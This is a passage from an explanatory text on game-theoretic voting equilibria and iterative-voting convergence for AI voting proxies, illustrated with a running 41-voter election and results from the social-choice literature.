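Bailey and Tovey also prove that a rule is strategy-proof, meaning that no voter can ever gain by misreporting, exactly when honesty is its only minimally dishonest equilibrium. If honesty is always a best response, a minimally dishonest voter has no reason to report anything else. Conversely, if honesty is an equilibrium for every possible set of preferences, an honest report is a best response to every set of reports the others could make. The same argument works for plain truth bias, so the two refinements can select different equilibria only under rules where a voter can gain by misreporting.

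A strategy-proof rule doesn't guarantee honest reports. Under the median rule on the line from A through C to B, C wins if the 41 proxies are honest, and no proxy can ever gain by lying. But all 41 reporting B is also an equilibrium, because the median stays at B if any one proxy changes its report. An organiser who adopts such a rule therefore still needs proxies that report honestly by default.

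### Abstaining when the ballot makes no difference

If casting a ballot uses a little money or computation, a designer might have the proxy abstain whenever its vote can't affect the result. This default is far less stable. Desmedt and Elkind (2010), in *Equilibria of Plurality Voting with Abstentions*, studied it in plurality elections where a random draw breaks ties. In equilibrium, nobody wastes a vote on a losing candidate, and a single winner has exactly one vote, because a second would also be wasted. Anybody who prefers another candidate could then force a tie by voting, so a single winner is possible only if everyone ranks her first. The only other possible equilibrium is a tie in which nobody abstains.

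The 41-voter election has no equilibrium of this kind, because no candidate is every voter's favourite and 41 votes can't be divided equally among two or three candidates. Breaking ties alphabetically doesn't create one. If nobody votes, A wins the 0–0–0 tie, so one of B's supporters votes and B wins. One of A's supporters then votes, and A wins the tie with B. B's supporter now abstains because the vote no longer changes the result. A would then win without any votes, so A's supporter abstains too, which brings back the 0–0–0 tie. No other set of ballots is stable, by a theorem of Elkind and colleagues.

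In another example from the same paper, the default alone changes the winner. One voter ranks Y>Z>X, three rank Z>Y>X, and ties go to the alphabetically first candidate. If the voters have truth bias, the only equilibrium is the honest one, and Z wins by three votes to one. If they abstain when their vote can't change the result, the only equilibrium has a single vote, for Y, from the voter who ranks Y first. Z's three supporters all abstain because each decides alone, and one vote for Z would only create a tie, which Y wins.

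Nash's theorem guarantees that an equilibrium exists once voters can choose their ballots at random. Desmedt and Elkind exclude such equilibria because they consider them unnatural in voting. Software can randomise easily, but the winner would then depend partly on chance.

### Voting as if other ballots might change

A *trembling-hand* proxy always assumes that its ballot might change the result. In the version that *Trembling toward Duverger* uses, the proxy assumes that each of the other ballots stays as it is with probability $1-p$ and otherwise moves to one of the remaining candidates at random. It then picks the ballot with the highest expected utility as $p$ approaches zero. Because several changes are much less likely than one, the proxy in effect finds the smallest number of changes that would make its ballot decisive and votes for the best result in that situation.

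In the honest 41-voter tally, a proxy for one of C's supporters sees 17 votes for A, 15 for B and eight for C, not counting its own. If a single ballot moved from A to B, the two would be level and the proxy could decide between them. C needs several changes to get that close, so the proxy votes for A, its user's second choice. More generally, if two candidates are each at least three votes ahead of everyone else in the count a proxy sees, it votes for whichever of the two its user prefers. The 41-voter election therefore has at least three trembling-hand equilibria, one for each pair of leaders:

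| The two leaders | A's 17 supporters vote for | B's 15 supporters vote for | C's 9 supporters vote for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | B | A | A wins 26–15 |
| A and C | A | C | C | C wins 24–17 |
| B and C | C | B | C | C wins 26–15 |

Nobody votes for their last choice, so a unanimous vote for B is no longer an equilibrium. More surprisingly, neither is a unanimous vote for C in most cases. If everyone else votes for C, the ballot cast by a proxy for one of A's supporters matters only if 20 others change. Those changes could bring either A or B level with C. Suppose the user's utility is 1 for A, 0 for B and $\rho$ for C, and a random draw settles ties. The calculation in *Trembling toward Duverger* then implies that the proxy stays with C only if $\rho$ is above 22/23 (about 0.96), which means the user must like C almost as much as A.

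*Trembling Hand Equilibria of Plurality Voting* (Obraztsova, Rabinovich and colleagues, 2016) gives an example of a plurality election with no trembling-hand equilibrium. It also shows that checking whether a particular candidate can be among the winners in such an equilibrium is NP-hard.

In *A Theory of Voting Equilibria*, Myerson and Weber (1993) start from the forecast instead of from changes to individual ballots. Voters vote according to their beliefs about which pairs of candidates are likely to contend for first place. The ballots are an equilibrium if the result justifies those beliefs. Myerson and Weber prove that such equilibria always exist. Their theory is about electorates so large that one voter has almost no influence, but the three rows of the table show how it works. If all proxies believe that A and B are the leaders, A and B finish first and second. If they believe that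 A and C are the leaders, A and C take the top two places, and C wins instead.

Whoever supplies the forecast can therefore choose whether A or C wins, and the forecast will prove correct either way. Honest first preferences put A and B in the lead, but a pollster who asked about two-way contests would find that C beats both rivals and might well name C as a leader.

Meir and colleagues object that Myerson and Weber's theory requires voters to reason about probabilities, which people are bad at, and that the proof doesn't show how voters would find the equilibrium. Proxies can do this reasoning, but they still need some way to arrive at the same forecast.

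### Using a margin of error without probabilities

Meir and colleagues propose a simpler rule that needs only the user's ranking of the candidates, not utilities or probabilities. The proxy starts from a published tally and treats every tally within a distance $r$ of it as possible, for example every tally reachable by adding or removing up to $r$ votes in total. One ballot *locally dominates* another if it does at least as well for the user in every possible tally and better in at least one. A set of ballots is an equilibrium if nobody is casting a locally dominated ballot. When $r$ is zero, this is ordinary Nash equilibrium. When $r$ is as large as the electorate, the tally carries no information and the proxy typically avoids only its user's last choice.

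In the honest 41-voter tally, the margin affects only C's nine supporters:

- If $r$ is 2 or less, A is certain to win whether any one of them votes for A or for C, so they stay with C.
- If $r$ is between 3 and 8, B might overtake A but C can't win. A vote for A then locally dominates a vote for C, and A wins 26–15.
- If $r$ is 9 or more, C might still win, so again they stay with C.

A proxy with very precise information and one with very poor information therefore both vote honestly, and only those in between desert their candidate.

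An equilibrium always exists if all voters use the same $r$, and proxies that start from honest ballots and revise them one at a time will reach one. *Plurality Voting Under Uncertainty* extends the model to voters with different values of $r$. But local dominance does little to rule out absurd equilibria. If all 41 proxies vote for B, a proxy for one of A's supporters has no reason to switch unless it allows for an error of at least 39 votes. Local dominance gives sensible predictions mainly because Meir and colleagues start from honest ballots.

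### Strong equilibrium and the Condorcet winner

All of these refinements let only one proxy reconsider at a time, which is why the seven A supporters who vote for C in the truth-biased equilibrium above are stuck. If one goes back to A, B wins, but if all seven go back, A wins. A *strong equilibrium* rules out such outcomes by requiring that no group of voters can change their reports together in a way that benefits every member.

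In *Strong equilibrium outcomes of voting games are the generalized Condorcet winners*, Sertel and Sanver (2004) proved a result for every voting rule that treats all voters alike and always elects a candidate whom more than half of the ballots rank first, as plurality and instant-runoff voting do. If the number of voters is odd, a candidate can win in a strong equilibrium under such a rule exactly when she is a Condorcet winner.

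If a majority prefers some rival to the current winner, those voters can all put the rival first, and the rival then wins whatever anyone else does, so the original ballots were not a strong equilibrium. Now suppose that the winner is a Condorcet winner and everybody puts her first. Any group that wants to replace her with a particular rival is a minority, so even if the whole group changes its ballots, more than half of the ballots still have her first and she still wins.

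In the 41-voter election, a unanimous vote for C is therefore a strong equilibrium. Only 17 users prefer A to C, and if all their proxies switch to A, C still wins 24–17. Only 15 users prefer B to C, so their proxies can't elect B either. The two groups have no reason to join forces, because each likes the other's candidate less than C. Both plurality and instant-runoff elect A when everyone is honest, but C is the only candidate who can win in a strong equilibrium under either rule.

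But an equilibrium that elects the Condorcet winner isn't necessarily strong, because that also depends on the ballots. Of the two trembling-hand equilibria in the table that elect C, the one where A and C are the leaders is strong. The other isn't, because A's 17 supporters are all voting for C to keep B out. If they returned to A together, A would win with 17 votes to B's 15 and C's 9.

One can also require both truth bias and strong equilibrium. The unanimous vote for C then fails because it contains unnecessary lies. In the equilibria that remain, nine of B's supporters vote for C and everyone else is honest. There are 5,005 ways to choose the nine, but the winner is always C. Obraztsova and colleagues show that in any truth-biased plurality election, all strong equilibria have the same winner. They also point out that an election can have a Condorcet winner but no such equilibrium.

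Sertel and Sanver's main theorem doesn't cover the Borda count, because Borda can reject a candidate whom most ballots rank first. With an odd number of voters, only a Condorcet winner can win in a strong equilibrium under Borda, but having a Condorcet winner no longer guarantees such an equilibrium. In the running example, C wins the honest Borda count, but the honest ballots aren't a strong equilibrium, since eight of A's supporters can elect A by ranking C last. If C's nine supporters dishonestly submit C>B>A and everyone else stays honest, C still wins and the ballots are a strong equilibrium. A's supporters can't elect A, because A then gets at most 34 points and B gets at least 39 however they vote. B's supporters can't elect B either, because their second-place points would lift A or C above B.

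Under the rules the theorem covers, no strong equilibrium exists when there is no Condorcet winner. Suppose A's 17 supporters rank B second instead of C, and nothing else changes. The honest plurality tally stays the same, but the majority preferences now form a cycle: A beats B by 26 to 15, B beats C by 32 to 9, and C beats A by 24 to 17. Whoever wins, a majority of users prefers another candidate, and their proxies can elect that candidate by voting together.

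Some of these threats may be less serious than they look. Sertel and Sanver discuss a weaker requirement, *coalition-proof* equilibrium, which ignores groups whose own members would break the agreement. In their example, three voters rank x>y>z, y>z>x and z>x>y, all three vote for x, and y wins any tie. The last two voters both prefer z to x and could elect z together. But if they agreed to do so, the second voter could then switch to y, create a three-way tie and get her favourite. The third voter likes y least, so she has good reason not to make the deal.

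### Coordination through a shared provider

Strong equilibrium is a demanding assumption for human voters, who would have to find like-minded people and agree on a plan. It is more plausible for proxies from one provider, which could exchange messages or follow a common instruction. In the original 41-voter election, the switch that elects C is possible if at least nine of B's supporters use the same provider. The switch needs no enforcement, because each of the nine proxies would harm its own user by going back to B.

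Proxies may be able to coordinate without communicating. Bravo-Furtado and Côrte-Real (2009) model voters who believe that a certain proportion of like-minded people will make the same choice as they do. Such a voter counts her choice as many votes, so she may think she can change the result even in a large election. People are usually wrong to believe this, but the belief could be accurate for copies of one model with the same instructions, the same poll and users who want the same thing. If the proxies for B's 15 supporters all reason this way, each compares 15 votes for B, which leave A the winner, with 15 votes for C, which elect C. Switching to C is also fairly safe, because if only eight of them switch, A and C tie on 17 votes and A still wins.

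A provider that can coordinate its users' proxies can also choose what they coordinate on. Suppose all 41 users have the same provider. If it tells the proxies that A and B are the leaders, A wins. If it names A and C, C wins. Under either forecast, no proxy could get its user a better outcome by changing its ballot alone, so an auditor who examined the proxies one by one would find nothing wrong. If proxies were only required to play a Nash equilibrium, the provider could even have all of them vote for B. A ban on dominated ballots would prevent that, but the provider could still choose between A and C.

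Competition between providers is a partial remedy. If A wins on honest ballots, a rival provider needs to draw only nine of B's supporters away from the dominant provider to elect C. But if the dominant provider has already moved the votes of C's nine supporters to A, the rival needs to draw away at least 18 users, including all nine of C's supporters and nine of B's.

A provider with good intentions faces a related problem, because its users want different things. If it helps B's supporters elect C, it harms A's 17 supporters, who may be paying for the same service. If there is a Condorcet winner, the provider can at least defend choosing her by pointing out that a majority prefers her to each of the others. It has no such defence when majority preferences form a cycle, because whichever candidate it picks, most of its users will prefer the same other candidate.

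## Convergence when proxies revise one at a time

Proxies that reach an equilibrium would stay there, but they may never reach one. Suppose an organiser publishes a live tally and lets proxies change their ballots until voting closes. When one proxy changes its ballot, this can give a second proxy a reason to change its own, which can then give the first a reason to change back. If this never stops, the winner depends on when the organiser closes the vote.

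*Convergence to Equilibria in Plurality Voting* (Meir, Polukarov and colleagues, 2010) introduced the standard model of this process, *iterative voting*. All voters start with honest ballots. Then one voter who can get a winner she prefers by changing her ballot does so, everyone sees the new tally, and another voter gets a turn. The process ends when no voter can get a winner she prefers by changing only her own ballot, so the final ballots are a Nash equilibrium. Voters know nothing about one another's preferences and respond only to the tally. For the model to apply to proxies, an organiser would have to let them revise one at a time and publish a new tally after each change, because proxies that all respond to the same tally at once can behave quite differently.

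In the 41-voter election, no proxy gains by revising its honest ballot, because no single change alters the winner under any of the four rules. One ballot can't overturn C's seven-point lead under Borda or its much larger lead under veto, or save C from elimination under instant-runoff. When proxies revise one at a time, A therefore remains the winner under plurality and instant-runoff, and C under Borda and veto.

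In a closer race, proxies have reason to change their votes. Suppose that A and B have 16 supporters each, all of whom rank C second, and that C has nine supporters, of whom five prefer B to A and four prefer A to B. Ties go to the alphabetically first candidate, so A wins the honest plurality vote. The proxy for one of the five then switches its vote to B, who leads 17–16. The proxy for one of the four switches to A, who wins the 17–17 tie. The two groups alternate until all nine votes have left C, and B wins 21–20. Each of the nine switches changes the winner, so a proxy given the closing time would have good reason to wait until then. The process ends with no votes for C, even though C would beat either rival by 25 to 16 in a two-way vote.

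### Why plurality converges

A change is a *direct reply* if the voter switches to the candidate who wins as a result. It is indirect if she changes the winner by moving her vote from the leader to a candidate who still loses. The *potential winners* are the current winner and every candidate who would win with one more vote. In the closer race, these are A and B throughout.

Under plurality with a fixed tie-breaking order, voters who start from honest ballots and always make their best direct reply must eventually stop. The proof that Meir gives in his survey rests on the fact that nobody ever deserts the current winner. If we take this for granted for a moment, the rest follows in four steps:

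1. The set of potential winners never grows. Each change takes a vote from a losing candidate and gives it to the new winner. The new winner is at least as hard to beat as the old one was, and no other candidate has gained a vote. Anyone who needed two or more extra votes to win still needs at least two.
2. A candidate who loses a vote drops out of the set. That candidate was losing even with the vote, so getting it back wouldn't be enough to win.
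3. Each voter only moves down her own ranking. She can elect any potential winner except the candidate she is leaving, and she picks her favourite among them. If she moves again later, every candidate she could elect was already available the first time, so she is settling for one she passed over.
4. With $m$ candidates, a voter can move down at most $m-1$ times. With $n$ voters, there are at most $n(m-1)$ changes.

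It remains to show that no voter leaves the current winner, $w$. A voter whose true favourite is $w$ has no reason to leave. The other case is a voter who switched to $w$ earlier. The latest change took a vote from a losing candidate, so the candidate who was winning before it still has all the same votes. Any candidate who replaces $w$ when she leaves has to match that earlier winner, and so was already a potential winner before the latest change. She could have elected that candidate when she chose $w$, but she preferred $w$.

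The only candidate she couldn't have elected at that point was the one she was leaving. If hers was the latest change, switching back would restore the previous winner, whom she likes less than $w$. If she moved earlier, the candidate she left has dropped out of the set for good.

The bound is loose, because a proxy never switches to its voter's last choice. Each switch must produce a winner the voter prefers to the old one. With three candidates, each proxy that follows this rule therefore switches at most once, so a 41-voter plurality election settles after at most 41 changes. The set of potential winners never grows, so the final winner must have been able to win the honest count with at most one extra vote.

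A platform might start from the ballots left over from a previous vote instead of honest ones. Meir, Polukarov and colleagues (2016), in *Acyclic Games and Iterative Voting*, prove that direct replies under plurality converge from any starting point within $m^2n^2$ changes, where $m$ is the number of candidates and $n$ the number of voters, even if voters don't always choose their best direct reply. For 41 voters and three candidates, the limit is 15,129 changes, which is too many for people but manageable for software. The starting point still affects the result. If the proxies all start by voting for B, they keep voting for B.

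### The loop that indirect replies create

Without the restriction to direct replies, three voters are enough for an endless loop. One voter always votes for a. Voter 1 ranks a>b>c, voter 2 ranks c>b>a, and ties go to the alphabetically first candidate. Voter 1 starts by voting for b and voter 2 by voting for c:

| Change | Votes for a, b, c | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Starting ballots | 1, 1, 1 | a |
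| Voter 2 switches from c to b | 1, 2, 0 | b |
| Voter 1 switches from b to c | 1, 1, 1 | a |
| Voter 2 switches from b to c | 1, 0, 2 | c |
| Voter 1 switches from c to b | 1, 1, 1 | a |

The last row has the same ballots as the first, so the voters can repeat the cycle. Voter 1 causes it. Both times she changes her ballot, she makes a win by moving her vote from the leader to another candidate she doesn't want. If she had voted for a after the first change, a would have won with two votes and the process would have stopped.

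Every change in this loop gets the voter the best outcome available at that moment, so telling a proxy only to play a best response doesn't rule out the loop. The designer also has to tell it to vote for the candidate it is trying to elect. This added rule doesn't give the user a worse outcome, because Meir and colleagues show that whenever a voter can improve the outcome, some direct reply does at least as well as any indirect one.

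The loop starts from a dishonest ballot, since voter 1's true favourite is a, but starting from honest ballots doesn't prevent it. In a nine-voter example from Meir and colleagues' 2010 paper, everyone starts out honest, one voter makes an improvement that isn't the best available to her, and two of the voters then end up in the same loop.

### Weighted votes and ties

The proof also relies on every vote counting equally. Shareholders' votes don't, and Meir and colleagues give an election that can be read as a small shareholder vote. Three investors hold one, two and three shares. The one-share investor ranks c>d>b>a, the two-share investor b>c>a>d and the three-share investor a>b>c>d. Other shareholders have already cast one vote for b, two for c and three for d, and won't change them. From honest ballots, the best direct replies can run as follows:

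| Change | Votes for a, b, c, d | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Honest ballots | 3, 3, 3, 3 | a |
| One-share investor: c to d | 3, 3, 2, 4 | d |
| Two-share investor: b to c | 3, 1, 4, 4 | c |
| Three-share investor: a to b | 0, 4, 4, 4 | b |
| One-share investor: d to c | 0, 4, 5, 3 | c |
| Two-share investor: c to b | 0, 6, 3, 3 | b |
| Three-share investor: b to a | 3, 3, 3, 3 | a |

When all votes have equal weight, a candidate who loses even one vote is out of contention for good, but here a large investor can bring back a candidate whom everyone has abandoned, as the three-share investor does in the last row.

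A different order of turns would have avoided the loop. If the two-share investor moves first, she switches to c, who wins with five votes, and nobody can improve on that. Meir and colleagues conjecture that under weighted plurality, some order of turns always leads to an equilibrium. With weighted votes, direct replies always converge if only two voters can change their ballots.

Convergence also depends on how ties are broken. If each tie is settled by a random draw, voters who start from honest ballots and make best replies still converge. From other starting points they can cycle, although some sequence of changes always leads out of the cycle. An organiser who wants to treat candidates equally without losing the stronger guarantee can draw the tie-breaking order at random and publish it before voting begins, as suggested in the 2010 paper.

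### Other voting rules

Plurality turns out to be unusually well behaved. Veto is the other common rule with the same guarantee, where a direct reply means rejecting the current winner. Two pairs of researchers, Lev and Rosenschein, and Reyhani and Wilson, proved this separately in 2012. Most of the other results in Meir's survey are negative:

| Rule | What can happen |
|---|---|
| Plurality and veto | Direct replies always end in an equilibrium, whatever the starting ballots |
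| Approval (name as many candidates as you like) | Best replies can loop, but some restriction on replies guarantees an equilibrium |
| Borda | Best replies can loop, and from some ballots no sequence of improving changes leads to an equilibrium |
| *k*-approval (name exactly *k* candidates, at least two) | As for Borda |
| Other rules that give points by rank | Best replies can loop |

The examples in which Borda and *k*-approval have no sequence of revisions that leads to an equilibrium involve only two voters, and Meir and colleagues think the problem may well not arise in larger electorates.

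In *Convergence and Quality of Iterative Voting Under Non-Scoring Rules*, Koolyk, Strangway and colleagues examined six rules that don't add up points by rank and found that best replies can loop under all of them, even from honest ballots. One is instant-runoff. Another, Maximin (also called Minimax), elects the candidate whose worst two-way result is best. Copeland counts two-way wins and losses, and second-order Copeland breaks its ties by how strong the defeated opponents were. Bucklin elects the candidate who needs the fewest levels of preference to reach a majority. Ranked pairs builds a full ranking from the two-way results, starting with the most decisive.

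Their example for maximin has four voters and three candidates. Voter 1 truly ranks y>x>z, voters 2 and 3 rank z>x>y, and voter 4 ranks y>z>x. When everyone votes honestly, y and z tie, and y wins because ties again go to the alphabetically first candidate.

- Voter 2 submits x>y>z, and x wins.
- Voter 1 submits z>y>x, and y wins.
- Voter 2 returns to her honest ranking, and her favourite, z, wins.
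- Voter 1 returns to her honest ranking, and her favourite, y, wins again.

Everyone's reported ranking is now what it was at the start. The same four changes also produce a loop under the Schulze method, with the same sequence of winners. Habermolt uses that method, so if its agents began to rank strategically, the winner of a small deliberation could in principle keep changing indefinitely.

Maximin resembles plurality in that one ballot can change a candidate's score by at most one point. Koolyk and colleagues therefore suspect that the difference in convergence comes from the number of possible replies. Plurality counts only the top name on a ballot, while maximin uses the whole ranking. Voter 1 uses this freedom when she ranks her least favourite candidate first to hurt x. But requiring voters to rank their intended winner first still doesn't guarantee convergence under any of the six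 rules.

### How often proxies would get stuck

Loops are easy to construct but seem to be rare. Koolyk and colleagues simulated elections with four candidates and ten voters, whose preferences were either completely random or single-peaked. For each combination of rule, way of choosing replies and type of preferences, they generated 1,000 elections and ran each one 100 times with different orders of turns. They detected no loops in millions of runs, but some may have occurred in the fewer than 6,000 runs that they cut off after 10,000 changes.

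There were few loops partly because about 78% of the honest starting points were already equilibria. From the other starting points, most combinations of rule and reply took fewer than ten changes on average. The order of turns affected which equilibrium the voters reached. Across the 100 runs of one election, most combinations reached several different equilibria, though usually fewer than 15.

How voters chose among equally good replies had a large effect on the speed of convergence. Nearly all the runs that hit the limit involved voters who picked the best reply closest to their previous ballot. Under Copeland with single-peaked preferences, such voters needed more than 25 changes on average. Voters who ranked the candidate they wanted first and the current winner last generally settled faster. So designing a proxy to make the smallest change that works, perhaps to keep its ballots close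 to the truth, could slow convergence for the whole population.

Ten voters with randomly generated preferences are a limited test. Larger electorates are even less likely to fail to converge, but mainly because a single ballot rarely affects the result. Meir and colleagues accept that their analysis suits small groups best. Convergence is therefore a practical concern for a committee or a small online deliberation. In a national election, proxies of this kind would nearly always leave the honest result unchanged.

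### Rules of thumb that guarantee convergence

If best replies can loop, an organiser could require proxies to follow a simpler rule. Meir lists several proposed rules. Under Second Chance, a voter whose first or second choice is winning does nothing, and any other voter moves her second choice to the top of her ballot. Each voter changes her ballot at most once, so the process stops under any voting rule. A "*k*-pragmatist" ranks the $k$ candidates with the highest current scores first, in her own order of preference. This guarantees convergence under maximin, Copeland and every rule that gives points by rank. Both guarantees assume that all voters start out honest and follow the same rule of thumb.

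In the 41-voter plurality election, the choice between these two decides the winner. If all proxies are pragmatists with $k=2$, they consider only A and B, so C's nine supporters move to A, who wins 26–15. If they all use Second Chance, B's supporters start switching to C because A, their last choice, is leading. After nine have switched, C leads A by 18 to 17. The process stops there because everybody's first or second choice is winning. The ballots are the same as in the equilibria where nine of B's supporters elect C, but the proxies reach them without coordinating. Second Chance has them switch even when the switch makes no immediate difference, as with the first eight.

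However, a proxy that follows Second Chance doesn't always get its user the best outcome it can. If her second choice is winning, it won't try to elect her first choice, even when one vote would be enough. A designer who wants the best outcome for each user would be tempted to ignore the rule in such cases, and convergence would no longer be guaranteed. The direct-reply rule for plurality doesn't have this problem, because following it never makes a proxy pass up a better outcome for its user.

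### Proxies that doubt the tally

Uncertainty about the tally can help proxies reach an equilibrium. Meir reports that under plurality, voters who follow local dominance always reach one. These voters never make a change that could backfire within their margin of error. The result holds for any starting ballots and any order of turns, even if voters have different margins. The guarantee for voters who know the exact tally is weaker because it also requires ruling out indirect replies.

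Convergence here depends largely on the voters' caution. In another model, voters with the same kind of uncertainty choose the ballot that minimises their worst possible regret. If their margins of uncertainty differ, there may be no equilibrium.

Surugue and Destercke (2026), in *An Enriched Model of Strategic Voting under Uncertainty*, explore how much caution is necessary. In their model, a voter can hold several margins at once and trust some more than others. She might put a weight of 0.5 on the tallies closest to the published one, 0.3 on a wider set that includes them and 0.2 on a wider set still. Let $S_k$ be these sets, $\beta_k$ their weights and $g(s)$ the effect of a change of vote if the true tally is $s$: 1 if the voter gets a better winner, 0 if the winner stays the same and −1 if she gets a worse one. One of their decision rules has her make the change if

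$$\sum_k \beta_k\Big[\alpha \min_{s\in S_k} g(s) + (1-\alpha)\max_{s\in S_k} g(s)\Big] > 0.$$

The number $\alpha$ measures pessimism, from 0, where only the best case in each set counts, to 1, where only the worst does. Surugue and Destercke conclude that the voters always reach an equilibrium under plurality if the weights decrease with distance and $\alpha$ is above 1/2, because the voters then behave much like the cautious voters in Meir's theorem.

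Surugue and Destercke also consider a less cautious voter, who treats all nearby tallies as equally likely and switches if more of them favour the change than count against it. They say convergence is not guaranteed for such voters and give an example with ten voters and four candidates in which two of the voters switch back and forth. But the example mistakenly counts one tally both for and against the first switch. That tally should count only against it, which leaves three on each side and gives the voter no reason to move. The claim may still be right, but this example doesn't prove it.

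An AI proxy that simulates possible electorates and picks the ballot with the best average result is closer to the less cautious voter, so the theorems about cautious voters don't cover it.

### Several issues at once

Earlier sections treated a yes-or-no question as safe from misreporting if the user cares about each question separately. With hundreds of ballot measures, her preference on one will often depend on the outcome of another. For example, whether she wants a new library may depend on whether the town also builds a swimming pool.

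Kavner, Meir and colleagues (2023), in *Convergence of Multi-Issue Iterative Voting under Uncertainty*, study votes in which a majority decides each issue separately and a voter can change her vote on one issue at a time. Their simplest loop has three voters and two issues, which we can take to be the library and the pool:

- Voter 1 prefers the pool alone, then both, then the library alone, then neither.
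- Voter 2 prefers neither, then the pool alone, then both, then the library alone.
- Voter 3 prefers the library alone, then both, then neither, then the pool alone.

If everyone votes honestly, each project gets one vote out of three and the town builds neither. This is voter 1's worst outcome, so she also votes for the library, and it passes. The library alone is voter 2's worst outcome, so he votes for the pool, and both pass. Voter 1 then withdraws her vote for the library and gets the pool alone, her favourite. Voter 2 then withdraws his vote for the pool, and the town again builds neither. At each point only one voter can get an outcome they prefer, and only in one way, so changing the order of turns would not break the loop.

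This loop occurs because each voter's view on one issue depends on the outcome of the other. Voter 1 always wants the pool, but she wants the library only if there is no pool. Voter 2 never wants the library, but he wants the pool only if the library goes ahead. Kavner and colleagues prove that such loops can't arise with yes-or-no issues if the issues can be put in a single order where every voter's view on each issue depends only on the issues before it. No such order exists here, because voter 1 needs the pool to come first and voter 2 needs the library to come first. The guarantee doesn't extend to issues with more than two options.

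Unlike in a single plurality vote, uncertainty about the tally doesn't rule out loops here. A voter may be unsure whether she wants the library at all, as well as whether her vote on it matters. Kavner and colleagues prove that voting on yes-or-no issues still converges if each voter is more certain about the issue she is changing than about the rest. A proxy could meet this condition by checking the latest count on a measure just before changing its vote on it.

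In simulated elections with 7 to 19 voters and two to five yes-or-no issues, loops were common when voters knew the exact tally and almost disappeared when they allowed for some error. Larger margins of error also made voters settle faster. An organiser might therefore do better to publish rounded totals than exact ones, if the proxies respond cautiously to the imprecision.

### Which equilibria proxies can reach

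Even when proxies are certain to stop revising their ballots, it can be hard to predict the final ballots. Rabinovich, Obraztsova and colleagues prove in *Analysis of Equilibria in Iterative Voting Schemes* that it is NP-complete to decide whether a sequence of best replies can lead voters from honest plurality ballots to a given set of final ballots.

The difficulty comes from the order of turns. In the election used in the proof, some voters will switch to their required final ballots only after a candidate they like better has lost a vote and dropped out of contention. A limited number of early changes can knock such candidates out. Choosing the right changes amounts to a known hard problem: given a collection of groups of people and a number $k$, find at most $k$ people such that every group contains at least one of them.

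An auditor who has only the honest preferences and the final ballots may therefore be unable to check whether the proxies followed the rules. The organiser can solve this by logging each ballot change. If the proxies start from honest ballots, they make at most about $mn$ changes, and anyone can quickly verify that each one was a best reply.

A proxy's default behaviour makes a large difference to convergence. Rabinovich and colleagues give a fast method for finding every equilibrium that truth-biased voters can reach from honest ballots. Each of these equilibria contains at most one dishonest ballot, so voters who start honest cannot reach the truth-biased equilibria that elect C in the 41-voter election, which contain seven or nine.

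Rabinovich and colleagues also study voters who abstain when their vote makes no difference. To make sure that the process ends, they assume that a voter who abstains can't come back. It then always ends with exactly one voter still taking part, who votes for her true favourite. Which voter that is depends on the order of turns, and in the 41-voter election the order can even make B win:

1. Thirteen of B's supporters abstain because B is losing anyway, and eight of A's abstain because A wins without them. A and C now have nine votes each and B has two, and A wins the tie.
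2. One of B's two remaining supporters switches to C, who wins 10–9.
3. A's nine remaining supporters abstain because they can't change the result, and eight of C's nine supporters abstain because C doesn't need them. C now leads B by two votes to one.
4. The voter who had switched to C returns to B, who takes the lead by two votes to one.
5. C's last supporter abstains, and so does one of B's two.

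B wins with a single vote, although most voters rank B last. Every proxy made the best reply available at its turn, so whoever controls the order in which proxies revise could produce this outcome without altering any ballots.

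## When proxies revise simultaneously or in groups

The convergence results for plurality assume that proxies take turns and that the organiser publishes a new tally after every change. But if the organiser publishes a tally every hour, all 41 proxies can read it within seconds and send in revised ballots before the next one appears. Kloeckner (2022), in *Cycles in synchronous iterative voting*, counts voting as synchronous whenever all voters can revise before new information comes out, even if they don't act at the same instant.

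One of Kloeckner's examples has 37 voters who use plurality. Ten rank a>b>c, 13 rank b>a>c, and 14 want c and are indifferent between the other two. If everyone votes honestly, c wins with 14 votes, although 23 voters rank c last. Here a voter deserts her favourite only if her second and third choices are in a close race and her favourite is clearly behind both. All ten of a's supporters therefore switch to b in the same round, and b leads c by 23 to 14. The race no longer looks close, so all ten go back to a, and c wins again. The winner alternates between b and c for as long as the polling continues.

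Truth-biased proxies, which report honestly unless a lie brings a strictly better outcome, would do the same if ties go to the alphabetically first candidate. At the honest tally, each of the ten can elect b by switching, so all ten switch. Each then finds that b would win without its vote and returns to a. If they took turns, one proxy would switch, b would win the 14–14 tie, and no proxy would have a reason to change again. The convergence proof for plurality relies on each change adding a single vote to the new winner, but simultaneous revision adds ten at once.

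Some proxies avoid this problem. As Kloeckner notes, Meir proved that, under certain assumptions, plurality voters who allow for a margin of error in the tally still converge when any number of them revise at once.

### How one update turns plurality into a runoff

Trembling-hand proxies, which vote as if each other ballot might change with a tiny probability $p$, usually settle at once. In *Trembling toward Duverger*, Weigel, Berriaud and Wattenhofer let all such voters respond to the same poll at the same time. Each voter first removes her own ballot from the published tally, which leaves the counts $q$. The expected utility of voting for candidate $c$ is then

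$$U^p(c\mid q)=\mathbb{E}\big[u(W(\tilde q+e_c))\big],$$

where $\tilde q$ is the tally after the imagined random changes, $e_c$ adds her vote for $c$, $W$ is the set of candidates with the most votes, and $u$ is her utility, averaged over the tied candidates if there are several. The difference between two ballots is a polynomial in $p$. When $p$ is small enough, the first non-zero term decides which ballot is better, and that term usually comes from the smallest number of changes that would make her choice matter.

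Their main theorem concerns elections that start from honest ballots. If both leaders are at least four votes ahead of every other candidate, a single simultaneous update makes everyone vote for the leader they prefer, and nobody then wants to change again. The proof has three steps:

1. Removing one ballot lowers any lead by at most one vote. Every proxy therefore sees both leaders at least three votes ahead of the rest.
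2. Suppose a proxy sees A ahead of B by $d$ votes. Each ballot that moves from A to B closes the gap by two, so $d/2$ changes, rounded up, are enough to make the choice between A and B decisive. A third candidate starts at least $d+3$ votes behind A, and the same number of changes can close that gap by at most $d+1$. It is still two votes short, so it can't win or tie even with the proxy's vote. The proxy therefore votes for whichever leader its user prefers.
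3. The leaders' own supporters already vote for them and continue to do so, while all other candidates lose every vote. Both leaders are still at least four votes ahead of the rest, so step 2 applies again and nobody moves.

Step 3 requires the proxies to start with honest reports. Otherwise, some of a leader's votes might come from proxies whose users prefer the other leader, and she could lose those votes in the update. The theorem holds for any number of candidates, and also when a proxy considers some changes more likely than others, provided that none becomes negligible compared with the rest as $p$ shrinks.

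These proxies therefore turn a plurality vote into a runoff between the top two candidates, without the organiser announcing one. In the 41-voter election, B is the runner-up and leads C by six votes, so the theorem applies. C's nine supporters all prefer A to B, so after one update A beats B by 26 to 15, and C, the Condorcet winner, gets no votes. The result would be the same if these proxies took turns.

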